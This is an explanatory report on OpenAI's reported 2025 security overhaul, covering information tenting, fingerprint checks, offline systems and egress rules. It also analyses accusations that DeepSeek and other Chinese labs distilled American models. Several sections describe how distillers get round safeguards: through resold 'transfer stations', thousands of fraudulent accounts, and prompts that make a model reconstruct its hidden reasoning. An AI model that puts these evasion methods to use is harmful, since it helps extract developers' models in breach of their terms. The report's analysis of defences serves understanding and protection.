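# OpenAI's reported 2025 tightening of internal security after DeepSeek

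## What the Financial Times reported in July 2025

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, then worth about $300 billion, had overhauled its internal security to protect its technology from rival companies and foreign spies. The newspaper said the work started in 2024 and sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with OpenAI's own. OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had copied its models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek had not commented.

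The article came out on 7 or 8 July. TechCrunch published its own version on 7 July, judging by the web address that a forum user, nyheder (2025), copied into *OpenAI tightens the screws on security to keep away prying eyes*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), published on the evening of 8 July, dates the Financial Times report to the same day. Both dates are probably right, because late afternoon on 7 July in California is already 8 July in London, where the newspaper has its headquarters.

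What appear to be the opening paragraphs are free to read in OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, a brief that seems to keep the newspaper's own headline. There the Financial Times credits its account to "several people close to" the company. McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, retold the rest at more length than most. Put together, the changes are these:

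- OpenAI practised information tenting. It limited knowledge of a project to named staff, who could discuss it only with each other.
- Staff had to pass a fingerprint check to enter certain office areas.
- OpenAI kept its most sensitive technology on computers with no internet connection.
- It blocked outbound network connections unless someone had explicitly approved them. Engineers call traffic that leaves a system for the outside egress, and this kind of rule deny-by-default egress.
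- It vetted staff more closely, strengthened security at its data centres and hired more security people.
- It added defences against distillation, of a kind the newspaper's opening paragraphs leave open.

The one detailed example is o1, a model that reasons in steps before it answers, which OpenAI developed in 2024 under the codename Strawberry. Only staff whom the company had "read in", or formally allowed to know about the project, could discuss it in shared office space. McKay wrote that everyone else had to keep quiet or take the conversation elsewhere.

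### What there is to steal

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called model weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. RAND, an American research organisation, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities, and notes that producing them takes large investments in data, algorithms and computing power. A thief who copies the file gets the result of that investment without paying for it.

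Model weights are hard to protect because a company can't lock them away, as it can a master copy of its source code, and still sell answers from the model. OpenAI explained the difficulty in 2024, in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*. The weights have to be on the machines that handle ChatGPT customers' requests and on the computing clusters where researchers train the next model, and attackers can target both.

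Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building or training models. Many are short enough to write on a page or memorise, and somebody who has memorised one can take it out of the building without a scanner or firewall detecting it. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, another post from 2024, lists these secrets and model weights among the things its research clusters must protect, and ranks unreleased weights as the most important. Stolen weights can be run at once on suitable hardware, whereas a stolen method is useful only to someone with the computers and data to train a model with it. McKay writes that stolen algorithms can go into use "almost immediately", but that is true only of weights.

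That person may well be an employee. Security specialists use the term "insider threat" for the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or misuses what they can reach. McKay gives the example of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom the Justice Department had charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies.

### What the sources said and what OpenAI said

As far as the retellings show, the concrete detail comes from people whom the newspaper did not name. One, who was close to OpenAI's security team, said that the DeepSeek episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous" and that the company had been expanding its security staff and practices "aggressively". Another, who was familiar with the tenting rules, complained that "you either had everything or nothing". The first source was well placed to know what the security team does, but also had some reason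 to describe its work as vigorous. The complaint about tenting is, if anything, more convincing, because the speaker criticises the company while taking the practice for granted.

OpenAI gave much less detail in its own statement. A spokesperson told the Financial Times that the company was "investing heavily in our security and privacy programs" and wanted to lead the industry, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. In the quoted remarks, the spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the use of fingerprint scanners or offline computers.

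The company also denied that any one event lay behind the changes, though the retellings differ on what it denied. City AM has "any specific breach", while Design & Reuse, a site for chip designers that carried a retelling from the news site Cryptopolitan, has "any single incident". DeepSeek's release was not a breach, because nobody has to break into OpenAI to train a model on ChatGPT's answers. If OpenAI denied only a breach, its statement doesn't contradict the sources' account of DeepSeek's role. A denial of any single incident is harder to reconcile with that account, but they could both be true, because a programme that began in 2024 was not started in response to a release in January 2025, even if the release sped it up.

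Nobody supplied anything that an outsider could check. McKay and SiliconANGLE, who between them list the measures most fully, cite no internal memo or policy text. They give no start date for the fingerprint checks, the offline systems or the egress rule. They do not say how many employees, rooms or machines the rules covered, and they mention no auditor or outside tester who had examined the measures. "OpenAI uses fingerprint scanners" could therefore mean one laboratory door or every entrance in every building. These gaps do not in themselves make the report doubtful, because companies rarely publish their security details and a newspaper with several sources inside a company is often the best evidence available. But they do limit what a reader can infer about how far the changes went.

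OpenAI's own publications make the reported tightening believable in general terms. By May 2025, a document for OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with governments, had promised that the company would keep investing significantly in physical security and in measures against insider threats. The promise was aimed at prospective government partners, who would want to hear it, and it concerned spending without describing any particular control.

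Sixteen months after the Financial Times article, AsiaOne published *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which cited five people familiar with the company's practices. They said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work, because most of the code was in a single repository. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights. One of the sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

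This is the closest thing to a second source on compartmentalization inside OpenAI. It supports the Financial Times's report that access to some projects was restricted. It also counts against the impression, which the 2025 coverage could give, that the whole company had begun to operate like an intelligence agency. However, the broad access it describes is only loosely dated, and some of it may predate the clampdown.

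### One article, many copies

Nearly all of the many articles about the story retell the Financial Times report, so their number makes it look more thoroughly confirmed than it is. TechCrunch retold the report, and bdtechtube's *OpenAI tightens the screws on security to keep away prying eyes* (2025) repeats TechCrunch's text. SiliconANGLE, McKay and The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* openly credit the newspaper, as does Wilkins's article for the technology site Futurism, *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*.

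The "multiple sources close to the company" that McKay cites are almost certainly the Financial Times's sources rather than new ones. City AM wrote of "whispers of internal leaks" without identifying a source. As evidence, all this coverage counts as one article.

The copies are still worth comparing, because their writers changed things on the way, and some of the changed versions are more striking than what the newspaper's sources seem to have said. The clearest case is the offline systems. An air gap is the absence of any network link between a system and untrusted networks. That is a stronger claim than "offline" in its everyday sense, since a computer can lack an internet connection and still sit on an office network with machines that have one. It is also quite different from a rule under which a machine may connect once somebody approves. The writers handled the distinction as follows,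 with Particle.news' *OpenAI Completes Comprehensive Security Overhaul to Shield AI Models*, a short news digest, as the last of them:

| Retelling | Offline systems | Outbound connections |
|---|---|---|
| McKay | The most sensitive technology is on computers that never connect to the internet | Blocked without explicit approval |
| SiliconANGLE | Portions of the infrastructure are "air-gapped" | "Deny-by-default" within internal systems |
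| Wilkins | "Airgapped Systems" in the headline; in the text, the company's computers are cut off from the wider internet | External connections need approval |
| The Decoder | Internal systems are offline unless approved | Merged with the offline rule |
| Particle.news | Proprietary systems are on computers with a deny-by-default policy | Merged with the offline rule |

The opening paragraphs of the newspaper's article, as reprinted by OODA Loop, do not contain "air-gapped" or an equivalent. The nearest phrase, in a one-line summary, is about isolating sensitive information. TechCrunch and McKay both use "offline", which is weaker and safer to rely on. SiliconANGLE and Wilkins use "air-gapped", which they may have found later in the article or chosen because it was familiar. Wilkins also writes that the company's computers as a whole are cut off from the internet. That cannot be literally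 true, since the machines that answer ChatGPT's users hold model weights and have to be reachable, according to OpenAI's 2024 explanation.

The evidence for the "airlocks" is even weaker. Wilkins wrote that OpenAI had installed electronic security airlocks like those in industrial cleanrooms, in addition to the fingerprint checks. The airlocks do not appear in McKay's or SiliconANGLE's account, or in the opening of the newspaper's article. Wilkins also openly guessed at another detail, adding that the increased physical security the Financial Times reported at data centres presumably meant guards. Without a second account, the airlocks are best left off the list.

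Retellings of the story also made smaller changes. McKay writes that the fingerprint checks control access to "certain office areas", while SiliconANGLE says sensitive laboratories and Particle.news says the offices in general. Particle.news also says the whole framework took effect in early July 2025, a date that seems to come from the article's publication and contradicts the newspaper's statement that the effort began the year before. TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* weakened the newspaper's "claims of having been targeted by Chinese rivals" to rumours that foreign companies might be looking to OpenAI for inspiration.

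### The order of events

Most headlines presented the clampdown as OpenAI's answer to DeepSeek. The dates fit that only in part.

OpenAI published its two posts on securing its infrastructure in 2024. In July of that year, the New York Times counted OpenAI among the companies "already locking down their technical operations", in an article that The Star in Malaysia ran as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The article also reported that Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, had joined OpenAI's board. Some 2025 retellings list his appointment among the signs of the new strictness, although he had joined the board a year earlier. McKay dates the start of the changes to "last summer", which agrees with the New York Times and is slightly more precise than the Financial Times's "since last year".

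The closed project around o1 also dates from 2024, before R1's release. That year, US authorities warned technology start-ups that China and other foreign adversaries were trying harder to get their data. In October 2024, OpenAI disclosed that a group with apparent ties to China had posed as a ChatGPT user and sent OpenAI staff deceptive support emails, as Fiegerman (2024) reported in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*.

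DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. On 26 March, OpenAI published *Security on the path to AGI*, which described using its own AI agents to detect attacks and bringing in the security firm SpecterOps to simulate them. The Financial Times published its article in July.

The best-known example of tenting thus predates the event that supposedly prompted the tightening. Tenting may also have been at its strictest then. According to SiliconANGLE, the person who complained of having "everything or nothing" also said that OpenAI had over time briefed more people on what they needed without giving them access to other projects. If so, tenting had become easier for staff to work with by the time the public read about it.

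Few of the changes can be dated with confidence to after DeepSeek. The Financial Times placed the stricter controls on information and the closer vetting of staff in "recent months", which only loosely suggests that they came later. Its opening described only the defences against distillation as added since DeepSeek. The claim that everything else accelerated comes from people close to the company. They may well be right, since a shock of that size would make a security budget easier to justify. But no published figure, for staff hired or rooms closed, shows a change of pace in early 2025.

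Wilkins speculated about two other motives. OpenAI had signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense about a month before the article, and Meta was luring away OpenAI researchers with sign-on bonuses reportedly as high as nine figures. Both are reasonable grounds for worrying about secrets in the summer of 2025, but they can't explain work that began a year earlier.

The US government has since taken a position close to OpenAI's on the accusation against DeepSeek. In a 2026 joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the NSA, CISA and FBI stated that DeepSeek had run organised distillation campaigns since at least 2024 to train R1 and another model, V3. If that date is right, DeepSeek was collecting answers from American models in the same year that OpenAI was restricting talk about o1 in its offices.

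## Distillation and the accusation against DeepSeek

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of misusing a product that anyone could buy. Most of the security changes reported in 2025 guard against intruders and disloyal staff, but someone can distill a model without being either.

### How one model learns from another

Distillation begins with a list of prompts, such as maths problems, coding tasks or legal questions, chosen for the skills the copier wants its own model to improve. A program sends them to the stronger model, usually through its API, a paid interface that lets outside software send requests and receive answers. People can also collect answers from a chat product such as ChatGPT, though more slowly. The copier saves the answers and throws out the bad ones. This is fairly easy for maths and code, since a computer can check a final number or run a program. For an essay, the copier may use another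 model to score it.

Engineers use the remaining pairs of prompts and answers to train a second model, called the student. The stronger model is called the teacher. A language model writes in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In training, the student processes the prompt and the first part of the teacher's answer, and the software adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's next token more probable. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(next token | prompt and answer so far) over every token of every saved answer. After enough examples, the student tends to answer similar new prompts much as the teacher would.

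Distillation can use small amounts of data. One example comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembling 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

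A teacher can do more than supply answers to imitate. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described two other uses in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A copier can have the teacher grade the student's attempts, then reward the student for those with high marks. It can also have the teacher write tens of thousands of new tasks for the student to practise on.

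In every case the copier learns how the teacher responds to the kinds of prompt it sent, but does not get the teacher's weights, its code or the methods that produced it. Toner (2026) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that distillation can help a developer speed up or skip some phases of training but cannot be used to steal a whole model. Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, put the weights of a leading model at several terabytes, which a thief would have to reach and copy.

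A company that distills another company's model also has to start again whenever that model improves. Anthropic accuses MiniMax, a Chinese company, of distilling Claude, and says that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Someone who had stolen Anthropic's training methods would not have needed to wait for the release.

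### The accusation of January 2025

Rumours that DeepSeek had used distillation began in December 2024, when it released V3, the model it built R1 on. They grew after R1 came out in January, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and very few other models could reason step by step in the same way. DeepSeek, a little-known rival, had caught up in about four months and at a fraction of the reported cost.

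OpenAI told the Financial Times that month that it had seen some evidence of distillation, which it suspected came from DeepSeek. Fortune reported that the company declined to give journalists details of the evidence. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Microsoft, its partner and investor, had opened an inquiry into whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorisation, which OODA Loop's *OpenAI claims DeepSeek distilled US models to gain an edge* later mentioned. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said publicly that there was "substantial evidence".

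The most specific detail came from Microsoft, whose security researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek were taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, a legal analysis that argues for sanctions. If Microsoft identified them correctly, DeepSeek had collected a great deal of OpenAI's output before it released R1. DeepSeek might have trained a model on the answers or used them to compare its own products with OpenAI's, and nobody published the logs that could show which.

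Just Security writes that the people were "exfiltrating" data, which makes the affair sound more like a burglary than it was. Exfiltration means moving protected data out of an organisation without permission, but OpenAI's own servers had sent the answers to accounts that asked for them. OpenAI objected to the later use of those answers, because its terms restrict customers from building competing models with its output. Toner describes adversarial distillation as a breach of contract, and AsiaOne states flatly that distillation is not illegal. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told the Chinese business magazine Caixin that neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026).

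### The memo of February 2026

A year later OpenAI repeated the accusation in more detail, in a memo it sent to the US House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026. Bloomberg and Reuters both saw the memo. Seetharaman and Arámburo, writing for Reuters, quoted OpenAI's reference to DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, a republished Bloomberg story, adds that DeepSeek was allegedly collecting the material to train R1's successor.

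In passages of the memo that Just Security quotes, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically. OpenAI said they had also got round its access restrictions by using third-party routers, which pass on a customer's requests and can hide where they came from. OpenAI told the committee that most such activity came from China, with occasional traces from Russia, according to Caixin Global. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reported that OpenAI accepted that distillation has legitimate uses but objected to people making "imitation frontier AI models" from its outputs.

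This charge was much firmer than the January 2025 one, because OpenAI now connected accounts to DeepSeek's employees and said how they had avoided its controls. But the passages quoted in the press give no number of accounts or answers and mostly concern collecting data for later models, so they add little to the case about R1. OpenAI was also writing about a competitor to lawmakers who were deciding how hard to press Chinese AI companies.

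The joint advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026 lists the American models from which DeepSeek allegedly took data for R1 and V3. The agencies may know more than they published, but the advisory is better evidence that DeepSeek distilled American models at some point in 2025 than that it made the first R1 that way. DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, so it can't have used two of the models on the list, Claude 3.7, which came out that February, and GPT-5, which came out that August. The list also omits o1, the model that R1 rivalled. DeepSeek published updated versions of both R1 and V3 during 2025, and the agencies may have confused these with the originals. However, the agencies also place the copying between late 2024 and mid-2025, before GPT-5 came out.

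### DeepSeek's side

DeepSeek has said little in public about the charge. Its fullest answer came in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper by Guo and colleagues at the company. The researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They also wrote that the data for V3's base model, from which they had trained R1, came from web pages and e-books, and that they had not deliberately added text generated by OpenAI's models. They conceded that some of the web pages contained many answers written by such models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

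Their account of the training gives some reason to believe the first statement. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, the researchers gave the base model maths and coding problems with checkable answers, let it try each one many times, and rewarded the correct attempts. They showed it no worked reasoning. Its score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. A developer who can do this doesn't need to imitate o1's reasoning, which o1's customers couldn't see in full anyway.

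However, the denial is narrower than the accusation. DeepSeek could have used OpenAI's answers in the stages between V3's base model and the finished V3, or to compare models, without contradicting what it told the referees. Mahmood, who testified to the House committee in April 2026, treats the case as settled and cites a DeepSeek paper that describes using "external data" to improve R1. That phrase could cover human writing or any model's output, so it doesn't show that the data came from OpenAI. The fairest conclusion about R1 itself is that OpenAI has given the public neither its evidence nor a reason to disbelieve the *Nature* paper, and that Microsoft's observation remains unexplained.

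Chinese officials have mostly defended distillation as a general practice. The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to intellectual property, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese regulators told American officials that distillation was a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft. A US official told Reuters that the regulators made no firm commitments.

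Some American companies are uneasy about the campaign against distillation too. Caixin Global reported that in July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, which Meta and Microsoft also signed, urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised data collection. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that the American developers themselves face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations over their training material.

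### What the largest published figures amount to

In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI has never published comparable numbers for DeepSeek.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens, at an assumed 1,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 13 billion |
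| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 3.4 billion |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.15 billion |

The last column assumes 1,000 tokens per exchange because Anthropic did not say how long the exchanges were. At that length, 16 million exchanges come to 16 billion tokens of training text, or about 12 billion words, which would fill 120,000 books of 100,000 words each. The true total could be several times larger, since a coding session can run to many thousands of tokens. At 5,000 tokens per exchange, it would be 80 billion. It could also be smaller, because a request to grade an answer may return only a few words. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" for six Chinese companies, which is consistent with an average of roughly 1,000 tokens per exchange but too vague to confirm it.

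Sixteen billion tokens is a lot of text to take from a competitor, but it would make up less than 1% of the text collection behind a leading model, which Toner describes as running to several trillion words. A developer would use the distilled text late in training, to teach particular skills to a model that already has a broad command of language. This is also how the Shanghai researchers could do something useful with only 10,750 examples. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, about 1% of Anthropic's total, are therefore not trivial, though they are far too few to make a model on their own.

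Anthropic attributed the campaigns by matching internet addresses, payment methods and request metadata, and says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. It didn't publish the underlying records. It also has a policy interest in the accusation, since it supports limits on chip exports to China and argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for them. But its claims are detailed enough that it would be embarrassing to get them wrong, and they are consistent with what OpenAI told Congress eleven days earlier.

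Informed people disagree about how much distillation improved the Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, AsiaOne reported. Toner largely agrees with them and thinks distillation is unlikely to be even the primary factor. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, but they infer this from the scale of the collecting, and a company can collect a great deal of data without gaining much from it. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the distilled data and comparing the results, which only the Chinese companies can do for their own models.

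### Which defences could stop a distiller

None of the four best-known measures in the Financial Times report would have hindered the distillation DeepSeek was accused of. Information tenting kept OpenAI's own staff from hearing how o1 worked, but a distiller needed only the answers o1 gave to customers. Fingerprint scanners restrict physical access, which a distiller doesn't need. Offline storage does keep an unreleased model out of a distiller's reach, but OpenAI has to put the model online to sell it. A rule against unapproved outbound connections may stop a stolen file from leaving the network, but OpenAI still has to let answers to customers through.

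The measures that do address distillation apply to the API and the chat products, and several predate R1. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other unsupported places in July 2024. When it released o1 that September, it showed customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage. The full reasoning is more useful for distillation than the answer alone, because a student model trained on it can learn the intermediate steps.

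Both measures can be circumvented. Chinese companies get round regional blocks through what the NSA, CISA and the FBI call "transfer stations", grey-market services that resell access from elsewhere. When a model's reasoning is hidden, a copier can ask it for a substitute. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's actual reasoning. In February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1 with its reasoning in full view, OpenAI began showing users a more detailed summary of its models' reasoning. One would expect the opposite if OpenAI's main response to DeepSeek had been to hide more from distillers.

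Identity checks are a better match for the unspecified defences against distillation in the Financial Times article. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document before using some advanced models through the API. One document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. The timing, less than three months after R1, supports this match, although OpenAI presented the checks as a measure against misuse in general. They make it harder to run thousands of accounts, but don't help much when a verified customer resells access or passes on the answers.

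Companies also try to find and ban suspicious accounts, but a single request from a distiller often looks ordinary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, notes that each of the common methods also has harmless uses. Companies therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as the same narrow kind of prompt arriving tens of thousands of times, shared payment methods, or new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage. Distillers respond by spreading their requests across many accounts. Anthropic's totals average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in normal use. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its distillation traffic with other customers' requests, and whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

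In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended a newer countermeasure, in which companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful for training. The agencies also warned that the Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such alterations. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing why. Toner similarly argues that tighter controls in general would probably flag legitimate activity and make the service harder for ordinary customers to use.

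Some copying doesn't require an account. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct attacks may be fairly easy to stop, but that buying other people's saved conversations is much harder to prevent. The first claim looks optimistic given Anthropic's experience. The second is surely right, because OpenAI can't control a conversation once a customer has a copy.

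Later reports don't suggest that OpenAI has solved the problem. On 30 September 2026 it accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covered reports that the two companies had trained newer models on the output of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its own safeguards. If those reports are correct, Anthropic's tighter safeguards shifted some of the distillation to OpenAI.

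### Why DeepSeek may have mattered anyway

The Financial Times's sources could still be right that DeepSeek made OpenAI more rigorous. Their remark concerns the company's mood and priorities, so it can be true even if fingerprint scanners don't prevent distillation. A company that has just seen a foreign rival match its best public model may well review everything a rival could take, including things this one had not taken.

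Whichever account of R1's origin is true, its release also gave OpenAI a sound reason to worry about protecting its methods in particular, which is the purpose of tenting. If DeepSeek worked out the training largely by itself, as the *Nature* paper indicates, then OpenAI's lead over a capable competitor was only months, and a leaked hint about the next technique could have wiped out much of it. If DeepSeek instead relied heavily on OpenAI's answers, it still had to know how to train on them, and OpenAI's unpublished training methods would have made those answers more useful to it.

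## Information tenting: who may know about a project

Information tenting limits how many OpenAI employees learn a training method, which protects knowledge that employees carry in their heads. People outside the Financial Times article have said more about tenting than about any other measure it reports, and only some of what they have said supports the newspaper's account.

### How a tent works

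A tent is a list of people. Going by the retellings of the newspaper's article and by what OpenAI staff have said about o1, the company ran one roughly like this:

1. The team picks a codename, so that people can put it on a calendar or a budget line without describing the work. A good codename means nothing. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote of Strawberry that "we just chose a random word", in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. The project's earlier name, Q*, was less discreet, because it resembles the names of two well-known algorithms, Q-learning and A*, and so invited outsiders to guess at the method.
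2. Someone in charge reads people in. The phrase comes from American defence and intelligence agencies, where it means briefing a person on a secret programme, usually after they have signed an agreement to protect it. Nobody has reported who decides on admissions at OpenAI, or whether staff sign anything.
3. The company restricts the project's files to the people on the list. SiliconANGLE wrote that tenting walled off code and data as well as conversations. That takes permissions on every folder, code repository and chat channel the project uses, so that a colleague outside the tent who searches for the codename finds nothing.
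4. Members check before they talk. Under the rule for shared office space that McKay described, a researcher who wanted to bring up Strawberry at a colleague's desk had to know whether the colleague was in the tent, and who else was listening.

Software can enforce the file permissions, but the rule about talking depends on employees remembering it, and breaking it leaves no log entry for a security team to find. The Decoder describes the o1 rule a little differently, as a ban on discussing the project with its team unless one had access, and doesn't say where the ban applied. A rule only for shared office space would mainly prevent eavesdropping. The Decoder's version would also cover two colleagues talking in a closed room, where a curious friend is more likely to ask about the project.

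City AM treated the tents as physical places, writing that projects like Strawberry were now developed in offline "tented" research zones. The other retellings list tenting and offline computers as separate measures, and a project can have either one without the other. City AM also wrote that OpenAI walls off even senior staff from one another, which can't be true at the very top. In an interview, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), chief research officer Mark Chen said that every month or two he and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one deeply, and rank them. At least two people therefore know about every research project, or nearly every one.

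### The Strawberry case

The best support for the Strawberry example is a Reuters report from July 2024, a year before the Financial Times article. Newspapers carried it in several versions, including The Star's *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024). In TechCentral's version, a person familiar with the project said that the way Strawberry worked was "a tightly kept secret even within OpenAI". Neither news organisation named its sources, so the same person may have talked to both. But Reuters's source described the secrecy six months before DeepSeek released R1, when it was not yet part of a story about Chinese rivals and the source had no clampdown to explain or promote.

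The same Reuters report shows how much information leaked. Reuters saw a copy of an internal document about Strawberry in May 2024, according to the excerpt on OODA Loop. The document described a plan for the models to navigate the internet on their own and carry out what OpenAI called "deep research". OpenAI released a product with that name in February 2025, so a competitor who read the news in July 2024 had about seven months' notice. Two other people told Reuters that earlier in 2024 they had watched demonstrations of what OpenAI staff had told them was Q*. Q* had been in the news since 2023, when Reuters reported that people inside the company saw it as a breakthrough, according to The Star.

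Strawberry's existence, its codename and what OpenAI wanted to do with it all leaked, but the method stayed better hidden. TechCentral's version compares Strawberry with the Self-Taught Reasoner, a technique that researchers at Stanford published in 2022. A model writes out its reasoning for many problems, and its developers train it further on the attempts that reached the right answer. A rival who followed that comparison would have had roughly the right idea, and DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero describes something related. But the rival would not have known which problems to use, how long to train, or which of the obvious approaches waste months of computing time. As far as anyone has shown in public, those details stayed inside the Strawberry tent.

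### What a shorter list is worth

A simple model shows why a company would put up with the inconvenience. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, or of falling victim to someone who steals it from them, during the time the secret matters. Suppose also that these chances are independent, so that one person's leak makes nobody else's more or less likely. The probability that all *n* people keep the secret is then 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times, and the probability that it gets out is

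1 − 0.999^*n*.

If each person who knows a secret independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 95% when 3,000 people know it (1 − 0.999^3000) and about 10% when 100 people do.

The 0.1% is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. The table gives the probability that a secret leaks for three group sizes and three levels of individual risk. OpenAI had just over 3,000 employees in mid-2025, according to *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) by French-Owen, an engineer who had left three weeks earlier. Chen put the research staff at about 500. The tent of 100 is a guess, because nobody has published the size of a real one.

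| People who know | 0.01% risk each | 0.1% risk each | 1% risk each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 500 | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If OpenAI's staff were as careless as the right-hand column assumes, a tent of 100 would probably leak anyway, and the company would do better to vet people or shrink the tent much further. The risk also grows with time. If the 0.1% is a yearly risk per person, a tent of 100 has an 18% chance of leaking within two years.

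But real risks are not independent, because one break-in can expose what hundreds of people wrote. GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us* recounts how a hacker got into a forum for OpenAI employees in 2023 and gained access to internal secrets. If the whole 0.1% came from a single event like this that exposed everyone's messages, the secret would have a 0.1% chance of getting out whether 100 people or 3,000 knew it. Shortening the list would not reduce that risk unless the tent also kept its messages somewhere else. Chen's spreadsheet is a similar weak point, since anyone who stole it would have an outline of some 300 projects without approaching any tent member.

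Tent members are also more likely to leak than their colleagues, because outsiders have more reason to approach them. Chen said that before Meta hired anyone from OpenAI, it tried to recruit half of his direct reports, all of whom declined. A recruiting campaign like that raises the risk for many insiders within the same few months. But the increase would have to be very large to cancel the benefit of a tent. If an ordinary employee has a 0.1% chance of leaking, 100 insiders would each need a chance of about 3%, thirty times as high, to match the total risk from 3,000 ordinary employees.

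The number of people who know a secret also tends to grow, because OpenAI can close a departing researcher's accounts but can't make the researcher forget how a model works. Jerry Tworek, for example, worked on the approach that went from Q* to Strawberry to o1 and has since left the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. Counting only current staff therefore understates how many people know about a project.

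### What it cost the people inside and outside

The complaint that staff "had everything or nothing" may mean that a person admitted to a project saw all of it, including parts irrelevant to their job, while everyone else saw none. Or it may mean that OpenAI put many sensitive projects under one tent, so that admission to one gave access to all of them. Either way, a manager who needed a specialist's help with one component had to either tell the specialist far too much or do without the help.

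OpenAI's later change, which read in more people but told each of them only what they needed to know, may have made the secrets safer even though more people had access. Suppose a tent has 100 people who all know the same ten secrets, and each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking. Each secret then has about a 10% chance of getting out, and a single leaker can reveal all ten. Now suppose OpenAI reads in 200 people but tells each of them only two of the secrets. On average 40 people know any given secret, and its chance of getting out falls to about 4%. The chance that at least one person leaks something rises from about 10% to 18%, but each leaker can reveal only two secrets. This arrangement takes more administration, because somebody has to decide what each of the 200 people needs to know and keep their permissions up to date.

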